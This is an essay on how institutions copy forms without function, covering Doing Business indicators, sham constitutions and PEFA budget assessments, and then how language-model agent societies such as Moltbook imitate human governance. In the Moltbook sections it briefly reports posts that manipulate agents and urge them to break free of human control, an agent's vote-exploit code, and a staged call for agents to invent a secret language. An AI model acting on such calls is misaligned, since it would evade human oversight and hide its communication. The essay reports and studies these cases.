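*How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compares official and actual times for operating permits, construction permits and imports across more than 100 countries. The official times come from *Doing Business*, a World Bank report that relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries to say how long full compliance with the law would take. The actual times come from the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, in which firms described their own experience.

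LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), a summary of the researchers' later article, gives the median official time for a construction permit as 177 days and the median that firms reported as 30 days. Times also varied more within countries than between them.

Firms got through procedures much faster than the rules implied, so slow officials do not explain the gap between official and actual times. The size of the gap also matters less than whether the two rise and fall together. If firms everywhere took about a sixth of the official time, countries with longer procedures would still have longer waits, and the law would still affect behaviour. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found little sign of such a relationship. Favoured firms reported similar times almost everywhere. Times for disfavoured firms varied more, but they were not significantly correlated with official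 times either. Where surveys covered several years, actual times were as likely to rise as to fall after a government cut the official ones.

*Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that in Africa the gap grew as the formal rules became more burdensome. A demanding procedure gives a firm more reason to seek a private deal and an official more to sell, much as steep customs duties encouraged bribery in Kenya and Pakistan. A firm that avoids the official cost may still pay for the deal. The chapter opens with a line from Óscar Benavides, president of Peru in the 1930s: "For my friends, anything; for my enemies, the law." On this view, the permit law still has a function, which is to give officials something to bargain with.

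The comparison can make the law seem to matter less than it does. Firms that gave up on a permit, or never applied because they expected a long wait, have no waiting time to report, and the law may have burdened them most. The lawyers may also have imagined a more complicated building than most firms put up.

### Sham constitutions

The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg made a similar comparison in their 2013 article "Sham Constitutions", between the rights each constitution promises and the rights its government respects. According to their account in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the Problem of Sham Constitutions*, their index covers rights of personal integrity (such as freedom from torture), political and civil liberties, and social, economic and group rights. A country scores worst if it promises many rights and fails to uphold them.

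An index that counts broken constitutional promises measures the gap between form and function, but it is a poor guide to how well a government treats people. Suppose two governments violate the same eight rights, but one constitution promises all eight and the other promises only two of them. The second government scores better because it breaks fewer promises, although its citizens are no safer.

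Sudan ranked worst, closely followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the 25 worst, although Law and Versteeg considered its record on personal integrity undeniably bad.

A low score can also have different causes for different rights. A government can stop torturing prisoners without much money, but a poor government that promises health care to everyone may lack the clinics to provide it. Averaging the scores for both kinds of rights hides this difference.

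In *Constitutional Variation Among Strains of Authoritarianism*, Law and Versteeg also found that civilian dictatorships were less likely than monarchies or military regimes to adopt constitutions that openly admit how they rule. They suggest that monarchs can rely on tradition and generals on force, while civilian rulers depend more on approval at home and abroad. If so, how much a constitution promises depends partly on whose approval the rulers need, as the theory of isomorphic mimicry would predict.

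Adding a right on paper may also weaken the protection of other rights in practice. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue that a longer list of rights gives a government more excuses to ignore the ones it dislikes. For example, it can restrict protest in the name of a right to security. They tested the theory with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, data from many countries between 1946 and 2018, and a case study.

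### Unannounced visits and tracking surveys

Assessors who rely on documents can miss problems that nobody has recorded. In 2010 Timor-Leste received an A for its low stock of unpaid bills, and assessors in 2014 saw no immediate danger. That year a World Bank survey also tracked health spending down to local governments and clinics. According to Hadley and Miller, it found large debts to suppliers and staff that nobody had entered in the financial management system, and repaying these debts was leaving less money for other health spending.

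The same thing happened in Bangladesh and Nigeria. Bangladesh earned a B for procurement, but a World Bank study of its road contracts found that companies paid officials up to 15 percent of a project's value. In Nigeria, a review of 4,700 public projects found that 38 percent had never started. A budget document would list such a project like any other, so only someone who checked on it would learn that the road or clinic had not been built.

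Researchers apply this idea to staff by visiting schools and clinics unannounced and comparing the people present with the list of employees. They found on such visits that about a quarter of India's rural government teachers were absent. The payroll would not have shown this, since absent teachers still draw their salaries.

A single visit doesn't show which teachers account for the absences. An absence rate of 25 percent might mean that every teacher misses one day in four, or that a quarter of the teachers never come. Three visits on unrelated days would distinguish the two. If every teacher misses one day in four, the chance that a given teacher is absent all three times is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6 percent, whereas if a quarter never come, 25 percent of teachers would be absent every time. Occasional absence calls for better supervision, while constant absence suggests that some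 people on the payroll do not work there at all.

Visits also have limits, because some absences are legitimate, a teacher who is present may not be teaching, and staff may learn when to expect an inspector. Tracking surveys cover more of the system. They follow money and supplies from the capital to the places that should receive them, and they have exposed late transfers and missing funds. Hadley and Miller worry that donors now use such surveys less because PEFA has become the standard tool.

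### Payment for verified outcomes

Some donors go further and pay a government only for results that someone else has checked. This is mainly a way to give aid, but it can also show whether an institution works.

Suppose a donor offers an education ministry $100 for each additional child who passes a reading test run by independent examiners. If passes rise from 10,000 to 12,000, the ministry earns $200,000. If it adopts an admired foreign curriculum but no more children learn to read, it earns nothing, though a document review would probably have given it credit for the curriculum. The donor also doesn't need to specify how schools should look, so the ministry gains nothing by copying a model for show.

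A large rise in passes would suggest that the ministry could have taught more children before but had too little reason to. No rise would suggest that it lacks the staff, money or authority to improve schools, which is why Terence Wood feared that such aid would punish the neediest countries. Either conclusion requires comparison with similar districts that received no offer, because a good harvest could also keep more children in school.

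The method works only for outcomes that outsiders can count. Schools may drill pupils for the test or neglect subjects that earn no money. If the donor accepts the ministry's own figures, it is again reviewing documents, but with a larger reward for good ones.

### Scores as targets

A measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve the score itself. Some donors tie budget support to particular PEFA grades, and consultants use the grades to show that their projects have succeeded. Hadley and Miller describe a reform plan in Tonga that aimed to raise almost every grade below an A, and one in Kiribati that aimed to raise almost every grade below a B. Tonga's plan contained more than 35 actions that needed coordination across all its ministries, which the government had found difficult before. Hadley and Miller doubt that services would have improved much even if Tonga had carried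 out the whole plan.

PEFA does not recommend reforms, according to its guidance, but a finance minister who needs a better grade can publish a budget calendar much sooner than she can make every ministry follow it. A calendar was some evidence of an orderly budget office before grades mattered, but afterwards it may show only that the office knows what assessors look for.

The *Doing Business* rankings created similar pressure, because a low ranking could embarrass a government and perhaps deter investors. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues note in *Doing business in a deals world* that a controversy led the World Bank to set up an external audit of Chile's ranking in 2018.

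Indicators also reflect a particular idea of a good institution. In 2008, Norway's development agency assessed its own government and gave it a D for internal audit and another for information about the money that reaches schools and clinics. Norway's average was below those of Brazil, Georgia and South Africa. The government agreed that procurement needed work but saw no problem with either D. It considered its existing controls adequate, and it had no need to collect the school and clinic figures because municipalities run local services and answer to their own residents. Germany likewise has a strong fiscal record without the medium-term expenditure frameworks that PEFA rewards.

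The same D can therefore reflect a neglected duty in one country and a sensible division of work in another. Assessors can distinguish the two only by checking whether something else serves the same purpose, such as whether Norwegian residents hold their municipalities to account. In *A Stock-Take on African PFM*, Andrews also asks whether PEFA's model suits countries that adopt its rules but routinely fail to follow them.

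### Pretence or weak capacity

None of these methods shows why a gap exists. Officials may have adopted a rule for show, or they may want to follow it but be unable to. Andrews's 2010 study lists ordinary reasons why African budget laws had little effect. Some were so new that their detailed regulations did not exist yet, some needed coordination that ministries could not manage, and some met with resistance or lacked political support.

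Andrews (2013), in *PFM reform*, argues that governments often adopt reforms as signals. He expects this most where a government depends on outsiders, its problems are complicated and experts have already endorsed a solution. Uganda's PEFA scores improved, for example, but regular cases of mismanagement and corruption continued. He sees something similar in the United States, where the federal government has adopted several versions of performance budgeting without making spending noticeably more strategic. Both cases are consistent with signalling, but Uganda's treasury could also have learned new methods faster than its district offices did.

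The repeat assessments allow a rough test of whether governments reform mainly for show. Donors can read a budget more easily than they can watch officials spend it, so such governments should improve budget preparation faster than execution. Ronsholt found that the two improved equally. The largest difference was between central and dispersed tasks, as one would expect if new methods are harder to teach to thousands of people than to a few dozen. The test is not conclusive, because donors also deal mostly with finance ministries, and a government reforming for show might well start there.

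Andrews's 2014 article uses a survey of government accountants in eastern and southern Africa. Some had worked only in finance ministries, some had moved there from other ministries, and some had worked only in ministries such as health or education. The survey did not support his expectation that the last group would be less troubled by problems in the financial system, but that group was more attached to the existing rules, more doubtful about the proposed ones and less involved in designing them. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show how well anyone kept accounts. It does suggest that many people who leave a reform unused are not pretending, even if the ministers who announced it were.

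## How AI agents come to copy human institutions

Researchers can often trace a government's copied budget law to a consultant who recommended it or a minister who saw it abroad. An agent society's institutions are harder to trace. When the twelve agents in the village elect a council, the idea could come from the model's initial training text, later training, the agents' instructions, the software they use or one another. Several of these sources may contribute at once, and the council's minutes would look much the same in every case. Experimenters can separate the sources only by changing one and keeping the rest fixed.

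### Training text

A language model first learns to predict human writing, much of which describes people organising things. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that such models tend to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Councils, treasurers and majority votes appear in human writing far more often than arrangements designed for computer programs. A model continuing a story about villagers who share a grain store is therefore likely to produce a council, even if another arrangement would protect the grain better. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates an online technology forum, likewise describes its agents as reproducing cultural codes and conventions from their training data.

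The clearest evidence on whether agents copy councils from their training text would come from a model trained on text that never mentions them. If its agents still elected a council, the idea must have come from somewhere other than that text. Such a model would be expensive to build, so researchers usually look for signs of recall in existing models.

In the naming game, a program repeatedly pairs agents at random and rewards them for choosing the same name. The agents remember only recent rounds and never see the whole group, yet groups of them have settled on a single name. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models recognised the game and reproduced conventions from their training data. The original experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors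 are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they questioned took the game to involve one opponent, not a population. An agent that expected one opponent would keep the first name that matched, and because different pairs match on different names at first, the group would not agree. A few agents that persistently used another name could also overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the models were just reproducing conventions from their training data.

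The reply is convincing about which name wins, since no training text could determine that, but less convincing about why agents look for a shared name at all. In the village, agents could likewise get the idea of an election from training text, while their own exchanges determine who wins.

Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that models' recall of existing research may spoil results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When they informally questioned models about the game in early 2024, most said they had based their choices on the existing literature. In the standard game, people tend to refuse offers below about a third of the sum. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for recall by giving a player who refused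 40 points out of a possible 100, which made refusing better than accepting any lower offer.

In the altered game, refusing an offer brought 40 points, but only one of the twelve models put its boundary at 40. It was also the only one with special training in reasoning. Another model showed no clear boundary in the ordinary game, but in the altered game it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, losing a few points each time. That looks like a memory of human behaviour. A third model accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points in the altered game, which does not look like human behaviour. An agent that ignores its incentives is therefore not necessarily copying people. All twelve models ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the larger models now in use may respond to the change much better.

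Bin Tareaf also ran a naming game in which all 24 agents used the same model and saw the same ten names in the same order. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agents using seven of the eight models he tested still agreed every time, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. He concludes that the agents had agreed mainly because they shared preferences, and that they negotiated only when shuffling disturbed those preferences. Twelve copies of one model could likewise all propose a council without persuading one another.

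### Training that rewards human-like conduct

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If raters like polite, consultative answers, agents may hold votes because similar behavior earned good ratings during training.

This later training has a smaller role in the *persona selection model*, a theory that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2026. In this theory, a language model is like an author who can write many characters, and the AI assistant is one of them. Later training refines that character, but Anthropic thinks that human-like behaviour is the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked such behaviour. If so, the assistant may have habits that training never rewarded. For example, a model that plays a conscientious colleague may keep minutes because such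 colleagues do so in the text it learned from.

An experimenter could run the village with the same model before and after its later training. If a council appeared only with the later version, that would be evidence that the ratings caused it. Anthropic's theory suggests that both versions could produce a council, although the earlier one might behave too erratically to run a village.

### Prompts and personas

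The prompt is the text that a program gives the model before the model acts. It often includes a persona, with details such as a name, a job and a temperament. An agent whose prompt calls it the treasurer has therefore received part of the template directly.

Even the layout of a persona can affect how an agent behaves. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The payoffs stayed the same, but the cooperation rate between pairs of agents was 76 percentage points lower when their personas were in a descriptive format than when they were in a plain one. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) summarises research on agents that people actually use, which found that their conduct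 depended mainly on a file describing their personality and much less on how other agents responded. Some agents can edit this file, so a persona that began with the owner may become partly the agent's own work.

One test is to remove the titles and role names and see whether the institution remains. Some roles do appear without them. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents without assigned roles moved around a simulated space with a bar, and one of them began encouraging the others. Nothing in the prompt explains this role, but it may come from training text, where the cheerful organiser is a familiar character.

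### Tools and platforms

A platform can supply a ready-made institution, such as a vote button or a currency. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that rules about communication, the order of moves and how individual choices combine could change a group's results even when preferences, payoffs and identities stayed the same. Agents may also accept whatever a platform offers. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) cites research finding that defaults and suggestions can influence agents substantially more than they influence people.

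Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a small example. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that every example in its posting instructions used a community called "general", and that 63 percent of posts went there. They also compared behaviour before and after changes to the platform's rules. New limits cut new agents' first-day activity by 88 percent, but the agents' uniform vocabulary and flattering tone survived every change, so the researchers attribute those features to the model. The comparison has no control group, and it cannot show whether the flattery came from the text the model was first trained on or from later training.

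An experimenter could remove the vote button from the village. If agents then counted votes by message, they did not need the platform to suggest voting. Replacing the button with a lottery would show whether agents simply use whatever procedure the platform offers.

### Imitation among agents

If agents copy one another, a council should appear sooner in villages whose agents have seen another village's council than in other villages. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, because agents running on the same model may produce the same institution independently.

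The evidence for this route is mixed. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether agents could learn unfamiliar norms through interaction. They learned when they broke a norm themselves, but not from seeing others obey or break it, and training hardly improved this. Words seem to spread more easily. Hashtags spread quickly through groups in the El Farol experiment, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted their posts towards patterns that attracted upvotes. These settings differ too much for a firm comparison, but if agents pick up one another's vocabulary more readily than their rules, the form of an institution will spread faster than its function.

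*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) examines what agents believe about one another as well as how they behave. Twelve agents who each take two sacks because two is the default would pass a test of behaviour but might have no expectations about one another. In the paper, agents play a game about contributing to a common fund, and in each round the experimenters privately ask every agent what it expects the others to do and what it thinks they should do. The experimenters also remove parts of the set-up to find out which ones matter.

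### Who copies, and for whom?

The earlier division into template, copier, audience and environment helps with agents too, although some parts are harder to identify.

AI agents usually copy human institutions from written descriptions. Officials can visit a Danish ministry, but a model learns about it from text, and people write down constitutions far more often than habits such as a finance minister not calling the central bank. Training text does include some of these habits, because memoirs and novels record them.

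The copier could be an agent, the group, the model's developer or the person running the program. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, question whether a language model agent persists as one thing. The model keeps no record between calls, may answer the same prompt in different ways and can react strongly to small changes in wording. If the program's summary of past events omits the two-sack limit, the agent that voted for it has no record of it, whereas a ministry that loses a file still has staff who remember the decision. But Perrier and Bennett point out that companies also lack bodies and get a stable identity from practices such as law. A reliable memory and a registered account might give an agent a stable identity too.

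The council's audience is even less obvious, because no donor pays the village for having a council. The people who rated the model's answers may have been an audience long before the village existed. The operator is another if they keep the village running because the council's minutes are tidy. The village's environment is easier to change than a country's, since a programmer could connect the council's votes to the grain store in an afternoon.

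### Copying without a motive

States copy institutions to gain legitimacy and aid, but an AI agent may write a constitution simply because a constitution is a likely continuation of the text in its context.

Mimicry can arise without any wish to impress. A hoverfly's stripes, for example, survive because of their effect on birds. Training on ratings can work similarly. If raters reward orderly minutes and never check the grain store, the model will learn to produce orderly minutes. Training to predict text, by contrast, directly rewards resemblance to human writing, whether or not the institution in the text worked, and nobody has to be fooled. If agents form a council only because they learned to predict text, the council is a copy, but it becomes isomorphic mimicry only if someone later accepts its minutes as proof that the village governs its grain.

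An experimenter could test whether the audience matters by telling some villages that a funder will read their minutes and telling others that nobody will. If the first group wrote better minutes but took just as much grain as the second, the resemblance would depend on who was watching. This would not reveal a motive, because the model has learned from stories in which organisations also write better minutes when they face inspection.

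### The case for ventriloquism

Krause divides copying by governments into adaptation, insincere mimicry and ventriloquism. The first two assume a government with intentions. In ventriloquism, outsiders supply the reforms and the government as a whole intends nothing, which makes it the natural candidate for describing how AI agents copy institutions. Krause writes that such reforms follow "external prompting", and most agents also receive their instructions through prompts.

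Some of what looks like agent activity comes directly from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an access key could post as any agent on Moltbook, and that a researcher found that several of the most viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. More often, people influence agents indirectly, through a developer's training, an operator's prompt or a platform's tools. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with little autonomy may form a society of their operators rather than of the agents. Their example is trading programs, which interact in large numbers under an exchange's rules but only carry out strategies that firms have chosen.

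There are also good reasons to resist the comparison with a ventriloquist's dummy. Lee and colleagues accept that an autonomous agent can receive a broad goal from its user, provided the agent makes most of the decisions. A ventriloquist also chooses the dummy's words, but perhaps nobody chose the village's council. In the naming games that Flint Ashery and colleagues ran, groups favoured certain names even when individual agents showed no preference in separate tests, so no outsider had picked the result. Members of human parliaments also speak in words they learned from others, so learned language alone doesn't make an agent a dummy.

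Ventriloquism therefore fits a village whose prompt or software calls for a council. None of Krause's three kinds fits an unprompted council well, unless the agents go on to change the council until it suits their store. That would be adaptation, wherever the idea of a council came from. Krause also worries that ventriloquism keeps states from learning to adapt. The same could happen to agents if an operator rewrote the rules after every failure, because the agents would have no reason to revise the rules themselves.

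### Three ways to treat a copied skill

Even a sincere, well-informed copy of a human institution might suit agents poorly, because the original was made for people. Gurney and Morstatter argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) that economic institutions bundle things that usually go together in one person. When a household hires a plumber, the same person normally has the skill, owes the work, does it, answers for mistakes and receives the money. This makes sense because nobody can copy the plumber's skill into someone else overnight, and the plumber will still be the same person next week.

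A program's skill can be copied without its bank account or contracts, and a temporary program can exist for a single job. Some things stay scarce, including computing power, time and reliable checking. But an institution that ties one skill to one worker and one account may no longer be the only sensible arrangement, and Gurney and Morstatter think there may be many others that people have never tried.

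They illustrate this with a simulation of route planning. Sixteen original providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning skill served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks with payment set aside in advance. Only four tasks could run at once. The researchers ran the same scenario under three institutions that treated copying differently.

| | Ordinary market | Copy-and-clear | Fission and succession |
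|---|---|---|---|
| What copying creates | A new supplier | A skill to license, but no new participant | A successor to the original provider |
| Who owns the copied skill | The new supplier | The original owner | The successor |
| Who owes the work | The supplier that takes the task | A temporary program with no account | The original and its successors jointly, until one of them does it |
| Who is paid | The supplier that does the work | The owner | The member that does the work |
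| Participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary programs | 40 |

In the third arrangement, a successor inherits the original's standing commitment but not its money or its later history.

All 64 tasks succeeded under each of the three institutions, with identical routes, checks and completion times. The institutions differed in who existed, who owed the work and who received the money, but someone who watched only the planning could not have told them apart. The choice of outcome therefore matters when researchers test an institution's function, since these three differed in their effects on the accounts but not on the routes.

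The simulation shows that a computer can represent and run all three arrangements. Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge that it does not show that any of them is efficient, fair, stable or realistic. The researchers wrote the institutions in advance, so the planners did not choose or invent them. No task failed, so nobody had to enforce the shared duty. The original providers began with empty accounts, so it made no difference that successors could not inherit money.

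A failed task would be more revealing. In the ordinary market, a customer could pursue the supplier. Under copy-and-clear, the party that owed the work would be a program that had no money and might no longer exist, so the customer would need some claim against the owner. Under the third arrangement, the provider's other successors would presumably still owe the work.

Gurney and Morstatter searched several areas of law and business for an equivalent of the third arrangement. They found parts of it, for example in the division of companies, but no complete match. They treat it as a candidate for a new institution, which is reasonable given how limited the search was.

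### A conjecture about distance

In Mukand and Rodrik's model, countries at a middle distance from the leader do worst. The same could be true of AI agents, if distance means how much they differ from people in the traits an institution depends on. This is a conjecture, and there is no agreed way to measure that distance.

Twelve AI agents with permanent identities could use a rule of one agent, one vote much as people do. In a population that constantly copies and merges itself, the rule would be so obviously absurd that designers would try something else. The rule would be dangerous in intermediate cases, where agents have names, personalities and long memories but an operator can quietly run 500 copies of one of them. The election would still look normal, but the result would depend mainly on who could afford the most computing power.

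In the original model, the dip in the middle depends on experimenters bearing a private loss. Designers may bear one too, if customers and auditors distrust an unfamiliar arrangement. Without such a loss, designers in the middle would experiment as well, and the conjecture would fail.

Bin Tareaf's work is evidence of poor fit, though not of a dip. In one of his games, four agents chose how much to contribute to a common fund and could then spend points to punish one another. The option to punish raised contributions in the human experiment he used for comparison. Among the nine models he could compare, it significantly lowered final contributions in four, by as much as 53 percent of what each agent had to spend. Contributions tended to fall most in the models whose agents spent most on punishment. A proper test of the conjecture would keep one institution fixed and make its members progressively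 easier to copy.

### The convergence argument

Agents might also resemble people because they face the same problems. Krause mentions Pritchett's observation that successful tennis players have similar strokes because the human body allows only so many good ones. Similarly, a grain store shared by people or programs will run out if everyone takes too much, and there may be only so many good ways to prevent that.

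The work of the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon gives a general reason to expect AI agents to copy human institutions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi explain his view that large institutions arise because individual minds can process only a little of a complicated world. A buyer, for instance, can learn from a price that copper has become scarce without knowing what happened at the mine. AI agents also have finite memories, and each sees only part of what the others do. Gurney and Morstatter cite research showing that human institutions such as auctions and prices allocate tasks well among robots and software agents.

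That success shows that the form can work for machines, but people designed those auctions, so it does not show that machines would have arrived at the form themselves. Language model agents are not independent inventors either. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, which is good evidence that wings are useful, but an agent that proposes a council has learned from text describing many councils.

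Similar results may also have different causes. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in repeated dilemmas on a network and found that agents can resemble people as a group without making individual decisions as people do. In Bin Tareaf's common fund game without punishment, even the group results differed from people's. First-round contributions matched the human average in eight of eleven models, but final contributions matched in none. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, while agents based on seven of the models contributed more.

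The convergence argument is more plausible for some parts of an institution than for others. Any group that shares a limited store might need a quota, and agents that discovered one would have good reason to keep it. A weekly meeting is harder to explain this way, because software agents have no working week. If agents adopt the quota but drop the meeting, the shared problem probably explains more of the resemblance. If they keep both, they are behaving more like the children who copied every step of opening the puzzle box.

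Gurney and Morstatter propose searching systematically through possible institutions, including ones that people have never named. If the workable ones were repeatedly familiar, that would be evidence that human institutions do more than accommodate human limitations. The search would need to start from something other than a language model's suggestions, since those would begin with institutions that people have already described.

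## Institutions that AI agents set up among themselves

AI agents often start using the vocabulary of government within days, even when nobody has asked them to govern themselves. Most studies record what the agents write, which is weak evidence of whether their institutions work. On open platforms, people may also have steered the agents or written the posts themselves. The clearest evidence that such institutions can work comes from a small simulated fishery in which software carries out the laws that agents pass.

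### From Project Sid to Moltbook

The first societies of language model agents were closed experiments. A 2023 simulation called Generative Agents placed 25 agents in a virtual town. In 2024 the developer Altera ran Project Sid with about 1,000 agents and presented it as a step towards an AI civilisation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) classes both as closed and temporary.

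Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is much larger and is open to agents run by the general public. As on the discussion site Reddit, agents post in topical forums, called submolts, and comment and vote on one another's posts. People are only supposed to read. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent's personality, memory and instructions in text files and activates the agent on a schedule.

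OpenClaw works with any language model. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives Claude, GPT and Gemini as examples of the models behind Moltbook's agents. Researchers who collect the public posts cannot inspect the text files, which stay on each owner's machine. Their results therefore describe a mixture of models and instructions in unknown proportions.

### Counting mentions of government

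In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied nine days in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They searched this text for keywords in ten categories and found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 81,219 of cooperation. They concluded that the agents had developed the institutions that human societies took millennia to build in only three to five days.

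If each mention of governance came from a different post or comment, about one in five posts and comments mentioned it. But a count of mentions measures only form, because a keyword search counts a rule in force the same way as a proposal, a joke or a complaint that no rules exist. It also counts a repeated message every time it appears. One operation posted an identical instruction for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which would look like a busy economy in a table of keywords. In the village with the grain store, a hundred messages about the two-sack limit would add a hundred to the count even if every household still took three sacks.

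To measure function, researchers would have to check whether a rule had its intended effect. For example, they could test whether spam fell further in submolts that adopted a rule against it than in similar submolts that did not. The keyword counts include no such comparison.

Zhang and colleagues were sceptical about how social the agents were. Only 4.1 percent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8 percent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. Almost half of the submolts, 47.3 percent, became inactive within an hour of their creation. This last figure is the most relevant to institutions, because a forum without active members has nobody to govern, whatever its rules. The other two are less relevant, since an institution such as a tax office can work well without long conversations.

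The measured depth of conversation also depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues found no thread more than four levels deep. *The Moltbook Files*, which covers 12 days and more than six times as many comments, reports threads up to 31 levels deep, although most comments in its data were also direct replies to posts.

Votes on Moltbook do affect how prominently a post appears. The highest-scoring post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in Zhang and colleagues' data. Registered agents that never posted could have cast some of them, but one agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system to send 50 votes at once. Zhang and colleagues classed the four highest-scoring posts as attempts to manipulate other agents, several of which urged agents to break free of human control. A Moltbook score resembles an election result, but it may be a very poor measure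 of what the agents preferred.

### Tests of influence among agents

If an institution shapes behaviour, agents should act differently after operating under it. Li and colleagues looked for a broad version of this effect, AI socialisation, which they define as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in a society of AI agents. The definition excludes changes that would have happened anyway and responses to outside events.

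The researchers used 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments from Moltbook, dating from its launch to 8 February. A program converted each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers could then measure how much two posts differed in meaning, or how much an agent's writing had changed.

The average content of the site settled within days, while individual posts remained varied. Agents' writing changed only modestly between the first and second halves of their posting history, and the changes did not follow a common direction or bring it closer to the site's average.

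A further test asked whether agents learned from votes. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by one agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the popular ones and further from the unpopular ones:

Net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts

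Suppose an agent's posts about security score well and its poems score badly. If its next ten posts are 0.06 further from the poems and 0.05 closer to the security posts, its net progress is 0.06 + 0.05, or 0.11. A positive number means the agent has moved towards what voters liked. On Moltbook, agents' net progress centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

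Commenting had no measurable effect on an agent's later posts either. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. To allow for topics popular with everyone, they repeated the comparison with random posts from the same day and found much the same result.

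The researchers also looked for leaders, but the agents that received the most attention changed from day to day. The researchers published 45 posts asking for the most influential users or notable posts. Of these, 30 received no comments, and only one received valid recommendations. A council would struggle to lead agents that could not name its members. However, the agents may have missed many of the questions, since thousands of new posts appeared each day.

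These findings give good reason to doubt that Moltbook's agents influenced one another much in its first twelve days, but weaker reason to conclude that no rule worked anywhere. The tests measure the topics and wording of posts, so they would not detect an agent that began to obey a limit of one post a day but kept writing about the same things. An average close to zero can also hide a small group that did adapt. The result about votes is also in dispute, given the earlier finding that agents shifted their posts towards what attracted upvotes.

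### Crustafarianism and human steering

The best-known institution on Moltbook is a religion called Crustafarianism. In its theology, consciousness is like a crustacean shedding its shell. It has five tenets, a lobster god and a kind of life after death, in which an agent's memory survives through backup copies of its personality file. Zhang and colleagues counted 50 religious submolts. Although Crustafarianism made international news, its submolt had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

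Crustafarianism has many of the outward features of a religion, but its function is unknown. As with the John Frum movement on Tanna, an observer would first have to decide what it was for. If it was meant to preserve memory, its followers should have backed up their files more often than other agents did, but this is hard to check because the files are private. If it was meant to create solidarity, they should have helped one another more. This could be tested with public posts, preferably by comparing the same agents before and after they joined.

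It is also uncertain whether agents founded it. *The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate what agents did on their own from what people prompted. OpenClaw typically wakes an agent every few hours, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any time. The paper measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 11.6 hours scores about 1.7.

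Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. The paper treats scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

| Pattern of posting | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|
| Regular, treated as autonomous | 15.3% |
| Intermediate | 29.9% |
| Irregular, treated as human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares depend on how well the timing of posts reveals human involvement. An agent may post irregularly because its computer keeps crashing or because it only sometimes finds anything to answer. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be following a script its owner wrote. The classification showed no relationship with promotional language in the posts or with the characteristics of the owners' accounts. The paper's interpretation is that the measures capture different kinds of influence, but some of them could also capture very little.

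The paper's main support for its method is a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which every agent needed new credentials. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, which fits the idea that owners had to intervene. Elsewhere, the paper says that regular agents resumed first because they needed no manual work. These explanations contradict each other, so the breach supports the method less than the paper suggests.

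Other evidence also points to human steering. The breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time, an average of 88 each. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although software can run at any hour. Four accounts produced about 32 percent of all comments in one period, nearly all of them on a single day. They often commented on the same post within seconds of one another, which suggests a common operator. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people also used the site's security holes to stage a famous post that seemed to call on agents to invent a secret language.

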